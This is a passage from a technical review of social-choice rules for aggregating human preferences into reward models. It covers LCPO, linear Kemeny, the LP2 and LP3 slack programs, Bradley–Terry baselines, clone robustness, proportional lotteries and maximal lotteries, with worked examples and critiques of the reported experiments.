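The unanimity constraints made no difference to LCPO here, but they do in the nine-candidate setting with four features, where no linear reward puts the compromise M first. Suppose three voters begin their rankings B, M, A, C, D; C, M, A, B, D; and D, M, A, B, C, each followed by the opposites in reverse order. The majority ranking begins M, A, B, C, D. Some linear rewards put A first, but the unanimity constraints rule them out because all three voters prefer M to A. LCPO can put B first, and it returns the first voter's ranking. Without the unanimity constraints, it would have put A first.

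### Why it satisfies both axioms and two more

Ge and colleagues prove four properties of LCPO, assuming that every voter's ranking is feasible. The proofs are short.

PO holds because every ranking that passes the tests orders the unanimous pairs as the voters do. At least one such ranking always exists, because any voter's own ranking qualifies.

LCPO satisfies PMC. If the majority ranking exists and is feasible, the Copeland scores list the candidates in that order, without ties. The majority ranking also respects every unanimous preference, so the weights that produce it pass each test, and LCPO never skips a candidate.

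Majority consistency requires that if more than half of the voters rank a candidate first, the output also ranks it first. Such a candidate beats all the others, so it has the highest Copeland score and LCPO tests it first. It passes because its supporters' rankings are feasible and put it on top. Unlike PMC, this axiom needs no exception for infeasible cases.

Winner monotonicity requires that a candidate ranked first in the output stay first when a voter moves it up and leaves the other candidates in the same order. Suppose LCPO puts a first. Any candidate with a higher Copeland score must have failed the test for first place. When a voter moves a up, a's score can't fall and no other score can rise, so no new candidate gets ahead of a in the order of testing. The voters did not unanimously prefer any other candidate to a before the change, or a could not have come first, so the unanimity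 constraints can change only by requiring a to outrank more candidates. Candidates that failed before still fail under the extra constraints, and every ranking with a on top satisfies those constraints, so a stays first. The proof needs a fixed order for breaking ties between Copeland scores.

### What other rules give up

LCPO fails a fifth property, separability. Ge and colleagues' version requires that if a rule produces the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it also produces that ranking for the combined group. This is weaker than the pair-by-pair version that Noothigattu and colleagues had tested.

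The original proof of this failure uses seven candidates, but three are enough if the example can rely on tie-breaking. If a, b and c lie on three separate features, every ranking is feasible and LCPO is the same as Copeland. In the first group, three voters rank b ≻ a ≻ c, two rank a ≻ c ≻ b and two rank c ≻ b ≻ a. Each candidate beats one other, so all three tie, and alphabetical tie-breaking gives a ≻ b ≻ c. The second group has two voters, both with the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, so its output is the same. In the combined group, b beats both a and c by 5 votes to 4, and the output is b ≻ a ≻ c.

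The Kemeny rule is a natural alternative. It counts a disagreement each time a voter ranks a pair in the opposite order, and chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements. Linear Kemeny does the same but considers only feasible rankings. It is the loss-based rule whose loss is the number of reversed preferences, and the theorem against convex losses does not cover it because this loss is not convex. Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC because a majority ranking, when feasible, has the fewest possible disagreements on every pair at once. It is separable because the number of disagreements for two groups combined is the sum of the numbers for each group.

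With all rankings available, Kemeny also respects unanimity. With a linear reward it can fail, which Ge and colleagues show with 20 candidates, seven features and six voters. The candidates form seven groups, and the voters all agree on the order of the groups. Within each group, the order depends on only two of the weights:

- Candidate 1 outranks candidate 2 if θ₁ > θ₂.
- The order is 3, 4, 5 if θ₂ > θ₃, and 5, 4, 3 if θ₂ < θ₃.
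- Five more groups of three depend in the same way on θ₃ > θ₄, θ₄ > θ₅, θ₅ > θ₆, θ₆ > θ₇ and θ₇ > θ₁.

The seven inequalities can't all hold, since together they would make θ₁ greater than itself. All six voters rank candidate 1 first and candidate 2 second, and each reverses a different group of three. A linear reward has to reverse at least one of these groups or candidates 1 and 2. Reversing a group changes the order of three pairs, whereas reversing candidates 1 and 2 changes only one. The ranking that puts 2 above 1 has 24 disagreements with the six voters in total, and the best alternative has 30. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks 2 first, even though every voter prefers 1 to 2. By the same count, four voters and 14 candidates would be enough to produce this result.

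Imposing unanimity on linear Kemeny, as LCPO does with Copeland, makes it satisfy PO but violate separability. In the example, candidate 1 must now outrank candidate 2, and the six voters' rankings tie at 30 disagreements. Suppose the tie-break selects the first voter's ranking. In a second group of three, two voters share that ranking and the third has weights (1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2), which put candidate 2 first. The rule again outputs the first voter's ranking. When the groups combine, eight of the nine voters still rank candidate 1 first, but the voters no longer unanimously prefer it to candidate 2, so the constraint no longer applies. The ranking with 2 on top has 32 disagreements, against 34 for the ranking that both groups had produced. The rule therefore ranks 2 first, which violates both separability and majority consistency.

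Leximax plurality fills positions as LCPO does but replaces the Copeland score with the number of voters who rank a candidate first. Ge and colleagues prove that it satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and separability. However, it fails both PO and PMC, even when every ranking is feasible. If the only voter ranks A ≻ C ≻ B, then B and C tie at zero, and alphabetical tie-breaking puts B above C. PMC can also fail when tie-breaking isn't the cause. If two voters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, two rank C ≻ B ≻ A and one ranks B ≻ A ≻ C, then B beats both rivals by 3 votes to 2 but comes last. Plurality also does poorly on voters' total utility. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) show in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* that, with d nonnegative, normalised features, the best candidate's total utility can exceed the plurality winner's by a factor that grows in proportion to d times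 the number of candidates or of voters, whichever is smaller.

| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear Kemeny | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear Kemeny with unanimity imposed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Leximax plurality | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two Kemeny rules satisfy winner monotonicity. If a voter moves the winner up past k candidates, every ranking with the winner on top has k fewer disagreements with the voters, and no ranking's total falls by more than k, so the old output is still the best.

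None of these rules combines PO, PMC and separability, and Ge and colleagues leave open which sets of axioms a linear rule can satisfy together. LCPO also has a practical advantage over Kemeny, because finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. Ge and colleagues' method for the linear version checks rankings one by one.

### Voters whose rankings no linear reward can produce

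Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods. The paper has no experiments, so the case for LCPO depends on its assumptions. In a 2025 summary of the work, however, team member Evi Micha wrote that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse.

The main assumption is that every voter's ranking is feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can test this without collecting complete rankings, and that LCPO returns nothing if no θ satisfies all the unanimous preferences. For example, if three responses lie on a line and every voter prefers the middle one to both of the others, no response passes even the test for first place.

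PO and PMC require less than the full assumption. One voter with a feasible ranking is enough to guarantee that LCPO returns an output. The full assumption is hard to satisfy mainly when the same weights must score responses to many prompts.

LCPO also has no obvious way to handle many prompts at once. It builds a single ranking from the top down, but voters do not compare responses to different prompts. A developer could run it one prompt at a time, carrying the constraints on θ forward, but then earlier prompts would take priority over later ones.

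### Finding the unanimous pairs

LCPO requires only the majority's preference between each pair of candidates and whether any voter disagrees, not anyone's full ranking. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information by sampling voters, or by fitting a weight vector to each voter's comparisons and using it to fill in the rest of that voter's ranking. They note that earlier work has used the second method in several settings.

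Sampling can identify most majority preferences but can't establish that a preference is unanimous. If 300 randomly chosen people all prefer a to b, a developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of the population disagree. Collecting that many labels on all 45 pairs of ten responses would take 13,500 labels for one prompt. Smaller panels need fewer labels, but they can be unanimous when the population isn't, and the resulting false constraints can contradict each other. Suppose the population is split evenly among the three rankings of a Condorcet cycle, and a separate panel of three people judges each pair. About 2.6% of the time, all three panels unanimously agree with the population's majority. Those majority preferences form a cycle, so LCPO has no ranking to return.

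Fitting a linear reward function to each voter guarantees that every fitted ranking is feasible, but it only approximates preferences that aren't linear. It also requires many comparisons from each person and a record of who made them. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note that developers typically collect preference data without keeping annotators' identities, which can leave as little as one bit of information per voter. They prove that two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the distribution of weights in the population, provided the developer can sample many voters and compare responses that differ in any chosen direction of the feature space. Knowing this distribution would determine the majority preference on every pair, but a finite sample can't show that a preference is unanimous.

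A single dissenting vote can change LCPO's ranking, because LCPO treats a preference shared by 99.9% of voters like one shared by 51%. Suppose that 1,000 people hold each of the three rankings that began B, M, A; C, M, A; and D, M, A. LCPO ranks B first, M second and A third. Now suppose that one of these 3,000 people, who together make 108,000 comparisons on the 36 pairs, clicks the wrong button and records a preference for A over M. M still beats A by 2,999 votes to 1, but LCPO no longer has to put M above A. Since A has the second-highest Copeland score and some linear reward can rank it first, it moves from third place to first, above M.

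Trying to prevent this by treating any majority above, say, 80% as binding would lose the PO guarantee, which relies on every voter's ranking satisfying all the constraints. That is assured only when the threshold is 100%. In the Kemeny example, five of the six voters agree on the order of each group of three, and no linear reward can satisfy all those 83% majorities together with the unanimous preference for candidate 1 over candidate 2. For any threshold below 100%, a long enough chain of groups, with one voter for each group of three, creates the same conflict.

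Real unanimity is also rare in large groups. If each person independently has a 99% chance of preferring a to b, a hundred people will all agree 37% of the time, and a thousand will almost never do so. Halpern and colleagues accept that unanimity is unlikely in practice, but defend PO as a minimum standard because a rule that violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus. That is a good reason to check existing methods for violations, but the rarity of unanimity means that LCPO's unanimity constraints may rarely apply.

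LCPO is better suited to cases where the voters are written principles, which Hollender and Kraiczy emphasise. Mistaken judgments can still remove a constraint, but three principles and ten responses require only 135 judgments, few enough for a developer to check. Hollender and Kraiczy still look for guarantees within loss-based training because it fits existing pipelines. LCPO is instead a combinatorial procedure on fixed features.

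### From a ranking to a reward

LCPO determines the order of the responses but not how far apart their rewards are, and the later stages of training depend on those gaps. In the seven-candidate example, the weights (1, 0.2, 0.1) and (10, 2, 1) produce the same ranking, but X leads a* by 0.675 with the first set and by 6.75 with the second. Suppose the system originally gave the two responses equally often. After ideal training with β = 1, it would give X about twice as often as a* with the first set and about 850 times as often with the second, although two of the three voters prefer a*.

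Rescaling all the rewards to a standard range removes this difference, but the relative gaps can still vary. The weights (200, 2, 1) also produce LCPO's ranking. After rescaling so that X has a reward of 1, the rewards of Y, Z, −Z and −Y lie within 0.01 of zero. A system that mostly produces those four responses would learn very little from such a reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model barely separates the responses the system is likely to give, however accurately it ranks them. A reward model with a perfect ranking can improve the system more slowly than one that gets most pairs wrong. The paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory.

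A developer could choose the gaps by taking the weights with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss among all those that give LCPO's ranking. No such weights exist in this example, because the unrestricted fit puts Y well above a*, so under LCPO's ranking the loss keeps falling as a* and Y approach a tie. The developer would have to set a minimum gap, and neither axiom determines how large it should be.

The choice of weights also determines how the reward model scores responses that are not in the data. Suppose two new responses are at (0.3, 0, 0) and (0.2, 1, 1). All three voters prefer the second. The weights (10, 2, 1) also rank the second higher, with a reward of 5 to the first's 3. The weights (200, 2, 1) reverse this unanimous preference, giving the first 60 and the second 43. Both sets of weights pass every test that LCPO applies to the original seven candidates, so satisfying PO on those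 candidates does not guarantee satisfying it on new ones.

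## What does it cost to enforce the axioms on real preference data?

LCPO returns nothing if no linear reward can respect every unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues remove this limitation by letting each candidate's reward depart from the linear formula, and they measure how large the departures must be for both axioms to hold. On rankings by real people, the linear part of their reward reversed 1.39% of the preferences they tried to enforce, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley–Terry fit. However, they counted these reversals on the same comparisons they had used for fitting.

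### A correction for each candidate

The relaxed reward is

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c,

where ε_c is a correction, or slack, that applies only to candidate c. Large enough corrections can produce any ranking, so the goal is to use as little slack as possible. Let P be the set of pairs (a, b) in which a must outrank b. The program, called LP2, minimises the total slack Σ |ε_c| subject to

⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η for every pair in P,

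with every weight in θ between −1 and 1. The margin η is a small positive number that rules out ties. LP2 is a single linear program, and it always has a solution if P contains no cycle.

If the three candidates a, b and c lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and P requires b ≻ c ≻ a, no linear reward can put b first. Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate the correction by setting θ = 1 and raising b's reward by 1.001, which puts b ahead of c by 0.001. With η = 0.001, LP2 achieves a much smaller correction by setting θ = 0.0005 and raising b's reward by 0.0015, which gives rewards of 0.002 for b, 0.001 for c and 0 for a.

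The total slack depends heavily on the margin η. Dividing θ, the corrections and η by 10 gives a solution for the smaller margin, so the minimum slack falls at least in proportion to η, even though the required ranking is just as far from linear as before. A more useful measure is the slack as a share of the slack needed when θ = 0 and the features contribute nothing. In this example, θ = 0 needs a slack of 0.002, and using the features reduces that by only a quarter.

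For m candidates in a fixed order, θ = 0 requires a total slack of at most η⌊m²/4⌋, because the corrections can rise in equal steps of η from the bottom of the order to the top. Nasipuri and colleagues conclude that the total slack stays below a constant if η is no larger than about 1/m². This bound holds for every profile and every set of features, so a small total does not show that the preferences are nearly linear.

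They also construct cases that need at least half of this maximum. In these cases, all the voters agree, but the candidates' features are so close together that no permitted weights can separate two candidates by more than η/2. The corrections must supply the rest of the margin. Some of these cases need slack even though a linear reward could produce the ranking, because the margin is too large for the scale of the features.

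### Which majorities to drop when they form a cycle

No reward can follow every majority in a Condorcet cycle. Nasipuri and colleagues first consider keeping only the unanimous constraints whenever there is a cycle. This satisfies PMC, which requires nothing in that case, but a single cycle anywhere in the data would remove every majority constraint, including those favoring a candidate that beats all the others.

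LP2 drops fewer majority preferences. It orders the candidates by how many rivals beat them, from fewest to most, and drops each majority preference that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if every voter prefers a to b, then b has more losses than a and comes later. Copeland scores respect unanimous preferences for the same reason. A candidate that beats all the others has no losses, so it comes first and keeps all its constraints. The corrected reward therefore satisfies both axioms and ranks such a candidate first.

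The procedure can delete more majority preferences than necessary. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one loss, so the order depends on tie-breaking. The order A, B, C requires deleting only C's win over A, while A, C, B requires deleting two of the three preferences. When no majorities tie, the procedure deletes at most five times the minimum, by a known theorem.

### Testing whether a linear reward is enough

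Zero slack means that a linear reward can satisfy every constraint in P. Positive slack does not prove the opposite, since η may be too large. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore give a test that does not depend on η. Assign each pair in P a nonnegative amount μ_ab, with at least one amount above zero. A linear reward can rank every pair correctly exactly when no such assignment gives

Σ μ_ab (x_a − x_b) = 0.

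If some θ ranked every pair correctly, its inner product with this sum would be positive, so the sum could not be zero. The converse follows from Gordan's theorem, a standard result about linear inequalities.

In the example on the line, b − c is −1 and c − a is 2. Twice the first difference plus the second is zero, so no linear reward can give b ≻ c ≻ a. The same test explains the seven-candidate example, in which the majority ranked the compromise a* first. If each of a*'s wins over X, Y and Z gets weight seven and each of its wins over their opposites gets weight one, the weighted differences again add up to zero, so no linear reward can rank a* first.

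### Fitting the part that a developer can deploy

A new response has no correction, so a deployed reward model can score it only with θ. LP2 chooses θ to reduce slack, which may not give the best ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with four candidates at −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a single feature, and one voter who ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1, LP2 chooses a weight of about −0.016, which on its own reverses four of the six preferences, while any positive weight would reverse only two.

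A program that minimised the number of reversals would solve this, but it would need a yes-or-no variable for every pair, and such programs can be very slow to solve. Nasipuri and colleagues use a faster approximation, LP3, which minimises

Σ |ε_c| + λ Σ max(0, η − ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩),

where the second sum covers the pairs in P. It charges θ for the amount by which each pair falls short of the margin, and λ sets the importance of this charge relative to the slack.

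The paper reports that LP3 with λ = 30 switches to a positive weight in the four-candidate example and reverses only two preferences. However, the program as printed keeps the negative weight for every λ, because that weight needs less slack and its shortfalls add up to 5.10, compared with 6.89 at the reported positive weight. The candidate at 60 is so far from the others that ranking it wrongly creates large shortfalls, which outweigh several small ones. Distant pairs caused the same problem for ordinary loss-based rules.

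The penalty in LP3 is a hinge loss on majority labels, so LP3 closely resembles the majority-label losses that Ge and colleagues proposed. If a linear reward can satisfy every pair in P with margin η, LP3 finds one, and the linear part of its solution then satisfies both axioms.

When no linear reward can do this, LP3 may violate unanimous preferences. Every unanimous preference is also a majority preference, and the deletion procedure counts only majority losses, so P depends only on which candidate wins each pair. Choosing θ from P is therefore a majority-only rule, and Ge and colleagues proved that no such rule can guarantee PO with a linear reward. LP3 penalizes a given shortfall equally whether the preference is 5–0 or 3–2.

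### Results on synthetic and real rankings

In the main synthetic experiment, Nasipuri and colleagues used a random linear reward to rank 50 candidates, each with 25 random features. Eleven voters held noisy versions of this ranking, with noise ranging from none to enough to make their rankings completely random. Over 20 random seeds, LP3 reversed the fewest preferences and LP2 used the least slack. Linear Bradley–Terry reversed substantially more preferences than either, and the gap grew as the voters' rankings became more dispersed.

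The real rankings, hosted by the online preference data library PrefLib, come from tests of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five participants ranked four statements that a language model had written to combine their opinions on a question. A pretrained language model converted each question and statement into 768 features. For each trial, Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 elections and fitted one θ to all 2,000 statements, comparing statements only within the same election. They set η to 0.00001 and ignored the corrections when counting reversals.

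| | LP2 | LP3 | Linear Bradley–Terry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs in P reversed | 1.59% | 1.39% | 17.51% |
| Unanimous pairs reversed | 0.65% | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| Other majority pairs reversed | 1.91% | 1.72% | 22.71% |
| Total slack | 0.0021 | 0.0025 | None used |

The paper describes the difference between LP3 and Bradley–Terry as a 16.12% reduction, but it is a reduction of 16.12 percentage points, or 92% in relative terms. The difference between LP2 and LP3 is small relative to the standard deviation of each rate, which is about one percentage point.

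Judging from the percentages, about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, or roughly 760 of the 3,000 in a trial. Bradley–Terry therefore reversed about 17 unanimous preferences per trial, and LP3 about three. Most of the difference comes from narrower majorities, where Bradley–Terry reversed about 500 preferences and LP3 about 40.

The slack of 0.0021 is small, but so is the margin η. With θ = 0, each election would need slack of at most 4η, so 500 elections would need at most 0.02 in total. LP2 used about a tenth of that. The features therefore account for most of the required ordering, but this result depends on having 768 of them.

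### Reversals on the training pairs

None of the experiments tests θ on elections left out of the fit, although each trial left more than 2,200 unused. Such a test matters because there are many weights relative to the number of constraints. Four statements have three independent gaps between their rewards, so 768 features in general position can reproduce any rankings on 256 questions. If the features were random numbers, about 960 of them would be enough to reproduce 500 random rankings of four statements.

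The appendix repeats the experiment with fewer features, using principal component analysis to keep the directions in which the features vary most. The rows below are ordered from fewest to most features per question. The slack column gives LP2's slack as a fraction of the maximum slack that θ = 0 could need.

| Questions | Features | LP2 slack | All pairs, LP3 | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous, LP3 | Unanimous, Bradley–Terry |
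| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25 | 68% | 27.95% | 31.30% | 13.69% | 14.93% |
| 500 | 150 | 63% | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 500 | 200 | 60% | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | 6.70% |
| 100 | 50 | 60% | 22.76% | 27.96% | 9.97% | 11.13% |
| 500 | 250 | 56% | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 100 | 75 | 52% | 18.64% | 25.18% | 7.81% | 7.92% |
| 100 | 100 | 43% | 14.51% | 23.37% | 5.91% | 5.70% |
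| 500 | 500 | 39% | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 500 | 768 | 10% | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

With 500 questions, cutting the features from 768 to 500 raises LP3's reversals from 1.39% to 13.31%, even though the discarded directions are the ones in which the features vary least. Settings with equal numbers of questions and features have similar reversal rates, whether there are 100 of each or 500. We would expect both results if LP3 were mostly memorising the rankings. However, cutting features also removes information, so the results in the table aren't proof of memorisation.

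Memorisation is especially likely here because the participants' preferences depend on their own opinions, which the features do not describe. Five people may also agree by chance on a pair that divides the wider population. Ranking such a pair as the five do improves LP3's score, but it may make the reward worse for the next group. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that guarantees should also apply to unseen comparisons, but these results cannot show whether LP3 does better than Bradley–Terry on those.

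Raw slack is also a misleading way to compare these settings. With 100 questions and 25 features, LP2 needed a total slack of 0.0027, only slightly more than with 500 questions and 768 features. Yet the total was 68% of the maximum in the smaller experiment and 10% in the larger one.

LP3 doesn't consistently protect unanimous preferences better than Bradley–Terry, either. Bradley–Terry reversed fewer of them in five of the nine settings, including all four with 500 questions and a reduced number of features. This is probably because Bradley–Terry uses the size of each majority. When two statements have equal rewards, a 5–0 vote between them pulls the weights five times as hard as a 3–2 vote would.

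### How strong was the baseline?

Nasipuri and colleagues trained the Bradley–Terry baseline with every weight capped between −1 and 1, as in their own programs. But LP2 and LP3 require gaps of only 0.00001 between rewards, while the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39 on a 4–1 vote and keeps falling as the gap widens on a 5–0 vote. The cap is therefore much more likely to restrict Bradley–Terry than LP2 or LP3. A cap on the weights can cause reversals, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's example with one voter.

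The optimiser also stopped after at most 100 steps, and the paper does not report whether it had converged. With complete rankings and a separate score for each statement, Bradley–Terry would respect every unanimous preference, so its reversals must come from the shared weights, the cap or an unfinished fit. The experiment does not separate these causes. The Bradley–Terry fit took 2,979 seconds, compared with 722 for LP3, but this difference reflects the choice of optimiser more than the method, because the fit is a form of logistic regression and specialised software can solve a problem of this size much faster.

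The two methods also have different targets. LP3 fits the majority's choice on each pair, which is what the experiment measures, while Bradley–Terry fits the vote shares. Even with separate scores, Bradley–Terry would rank each election by Borda and reverse some majorities. The paper does not include a fairer baseline, a Bradley–Terry fit to majority labels without the cap, which would show whether LP3's advantage comes from the linear program or just from replacing the votes with majority labels.

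### Other measurements

Nobody else appears to have published a count of PO or PMC violations in reward models fitted to real preference data. In the red and blue experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, a trained reward model contradicted a majority preference, but the voters were simulated. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) used real preference data but measured excess loss instead of reversed preferences.

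The closest work is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained Bradley–Terry reward models, based on a language model with 8 billion parameters, on two datasets with several annotators per comparison and tested each model on 500 held-out pairs. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, models trained on every annotation had an average confidence of 67% in one dataset and 72% in the other. Confidence here is the probability that the model gave to whichever response it scored higher, so it doesn't show how often the annotators preferred the other response.

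Zhang and colleagues also report that these models agreed with 65% and 68% of individual annotators' labels. Those figures are not violation rates, because they include disputed pairs, on which no reward model can agree with everyone. The researchers released the individual annotations for both datasets, so one could count how often a reward model reverses the annotators' unanimous choice on held-out pairs without collecting new labels.

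## What do other standards of aggregation ask for instead?

PO and PMC concern only the order of the rewards on one set of responses. Other proposed standards cover near-duplicate responses, the share of answers that goes to minorities, the treatment of majority cycles, and the average benefit to people. Most methods designed for these standards still respect unanimous preferences, at least when each response has its own score or probability, but they agree much less with PMC.

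### Near-duplicate responses

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so a pool of responses may contain ten versions of one answer and one of another. This affects the Bradley–Terry fit because Borda scores depend on which responses are in the pool. In the example with five voters and three colours, red came first only because green made up more than a fifth of the comparison responses. Adding three more wordings of the blue answer would cut green's share from a third to a sixth and put blue first, without any voter changing their opinion.

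*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) formalizes this concern. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives the two scores within δ of each other and changes no existing score by more than δ. The definition assumes that the data contain the population's true vote shares, so sampling noise can't cause a failure.

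They use a population of three groups to prove that Bradley–Terry fitting fails this test. In this population, 40% rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 30% rank c ≻ a ≻ b and 30% rank b ≻ c ≻ a. People choose with some noise, picking the option they rank higher with odds of 10 to 1 when the two options are adjacent in their ranking, and 100 to 1 when the options are their first and third choices.

| Response | Average win rate | After adding a copy of c |
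| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 54% | 51% |
| b | 50% | 55% |
| c | 46% | 47% |

Adding the copy of c moves b into first place because b's 64% win rate against c now counts twice. PMC doesn't apply here, since the majorities form a cycle. Replacing the votes with majority labels doesn't remove the copy's effect either. All three responses start with a Copeland score of 1, but after c is copied, b beats two rivals while a still beats only one.

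The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose is to give each response a a weight v(a), equal to the share of the response space that lies closer to a than to any other response in the pool. The fit then minimises

Σ v(a) · v(b) · w(a≻b) · ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) + (λ/2) Σ v(a) · r(a)².

Suppose the response space is a unit square and the pool contains the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), the near-copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025, while the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy takes most of its weight from the response it resembles, so it has little effect on the rest of the loss.

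The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted average of their win rates. It satisfies unanimity for the same reason as the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. It fails pairwise majority consistency because, when the responses are evenly spread, the weights are equal and it reduces to the ordinary fit, which fails too.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the ordinary fit, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward at first, but those that mentioned art did after near-duplicates were added. The weighted fit's averages barely changed. The researchers built the dataset to expose the problem, so the test doesn't show how often near-duplicates distort real reward models.

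The weights depend on how the developer measures distance and where the response space ends. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer must now decide when two responses count as close, instead of finding duplicates. The choice of units raised a similar difficulty for Hollender and Kraiczy's evenly spread comparisons.

### A share for each group

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and 40% prefer B. PMC requires only that A have the higher reward. How often the trained system gives each answer depends on the next stage. The Bradley–Terry fit makes A's reward higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), so if the two answers were equally likely at first, ideal training with β = 1 would produce A 60% of the time. With β = 10 it would produce A 98% of the time, and as β grows, B's share approaches zero.

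Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose an axiom that rules out this last outcome. For every response that someone ranks first, the probability that the system gives it must be at least α times the share of people who rank it first. The factor α must be positive but may depend on the profile. If 60% of people rank A first and 40% rank B first, a system that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time has α = 1, which is perfect proportionality.

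No method can satisfy both the axiom and Condorcet consistency, which requires any response that beats every other by majority to get probability 1. Under Condorcet consistency, the system would always answer A, so B's ratio would be 0/0.4 = 0.

Pairwise vote shares alone also can't guarantee perfect proportionality. One electorate could be divided equally among the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ A ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B. In another, two thirds could rank A ≻ B ≻ C and one third C ≻ B ≻ A. In both, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each with two thirds of the vote. But a third of the first electorate ranks B first, and nobody in the second does.

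Kim and colleagues get around this by using an upper bound on the share of people who rank each response first. Let u(a) be the smallest vote share that response a wins against any rival. Everyone who ranks a first votes for it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed u(a). The method gives each response a probability proportional to u(a). With two responses, these probabilities equal the first-choice shares, but with more they usually only approximate them.

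They compared this method with standard RLHF on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. RLHF's choices beat a randomly drawn film in 78% of comparisons, but RLHF had a proportionality level of zero. The proportional method won 60% of comparisons and had a level of 0.49. A sharper version of the proportional method, which shifts probability towards responses with high u(a), covers the range between these results.

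### What the axioms mean for probabilities

PO and PMC have to be restated in terms of probabilities instead of rewards before they can be applied to such methods. Kim and colleagues' version of PO requires that, if everyone prefers a to b, the system give a at least as often as b. Their version of PMC requires that, if a majority ranking exists, no response be more likely than one ranked above it.

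These versions are weak because they allow ties. A system satisfies both if it gives every response equally often, or if it always gives the response at the top of the majority ranking. For the 60/40 split, this version of PMC allows any probability of A from 50% to 100%.

The proportional method satisfies a stronger form of PO. If everyone prefers a to b, then u(b) = 0 and the system never answers b. But the method can violate PMC. Suppose 30% of people rank A ≻ B ≻ C, 10% rank B ≻ C ≻ A, 30% rank C ≻ A ≻ B and 30% rank C ≻ B ≻ A. The majority ranking is C ≻ A ≻ B.

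| Response | Ranked first by | Smallest vote share, u | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 0.3 | 23% |
| B | 10% | 0.4 | 31% |
| C | 60% | 0.6 | 46% |

B is more likely than A, even though 60% prefer A to B, because A loses heavily to C and B doesn't lose that heavily to any alternative.

Perfect proportionality can also break PMC. The method that achieves it, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite response. For linear utilities, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences to such a method. In the example with seven candidates and three voters, however, random dictatorship would never choose the compromise a*, which everyone ranks second and which beats every rival by majority.

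### Letting the system choose at random

When majorities form a cycle, a scalar reward must go against at least one of them. A maximal lottery avoids this by using a probability distribution over responses. Let the margin M(a, b) be w(a≻b) − w(b≻a). A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q, the average margin of a response drawn from p over one drawn from q is at least zero, meaning that the response from p wins at least as often as it loses.

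The population that Procaccia and colleagues use has a cycle, so it can serve as an example. Before anyone adds a copy of c, a beats b by a margin of 28 points, b beats c by 28, and c beats a by 10. In a maximal lottery for this cycle, each response must break even on average:

- a breaks even if 28·p(b) = 10·p(c).
- b breaks even if 28·p(c) = 28·p(a).
- c breaks even if 10·p(a) = 28·p(b).

The solution is about 42% for a, 15% for b and 42% for c. Each probability is proportional to the margin between the other two responses. If a developer adds an exact copy of c, the two versions share c's 42% and the probabilities of a and b don't change. In the Bradley–Terry ranking, the same copy moved b to the top. But Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original.

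If one response beats all the others by majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. The five voters would always get blue, and a 60/40 split would always produce A. Maximal lotteries therefore satisfy the probability version of PMC but violate proportionality. They also satisfy the stronger form of PO. If everyone prefers a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every response, and does better against b itself. A lottery that gave b any probability would therefore lose on average to the same lottery with b's probability moved to a.

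These lotteries have an odd defect in that gaining support can lower an alternative's probability. Suppose a's margin over b rises from 28 to 40 points while the other margins stay the same. The lottery then cuts a's probability from 42% to 36% and gives c 51%. LCPO avoids this because it satisfies winner monotonicity.

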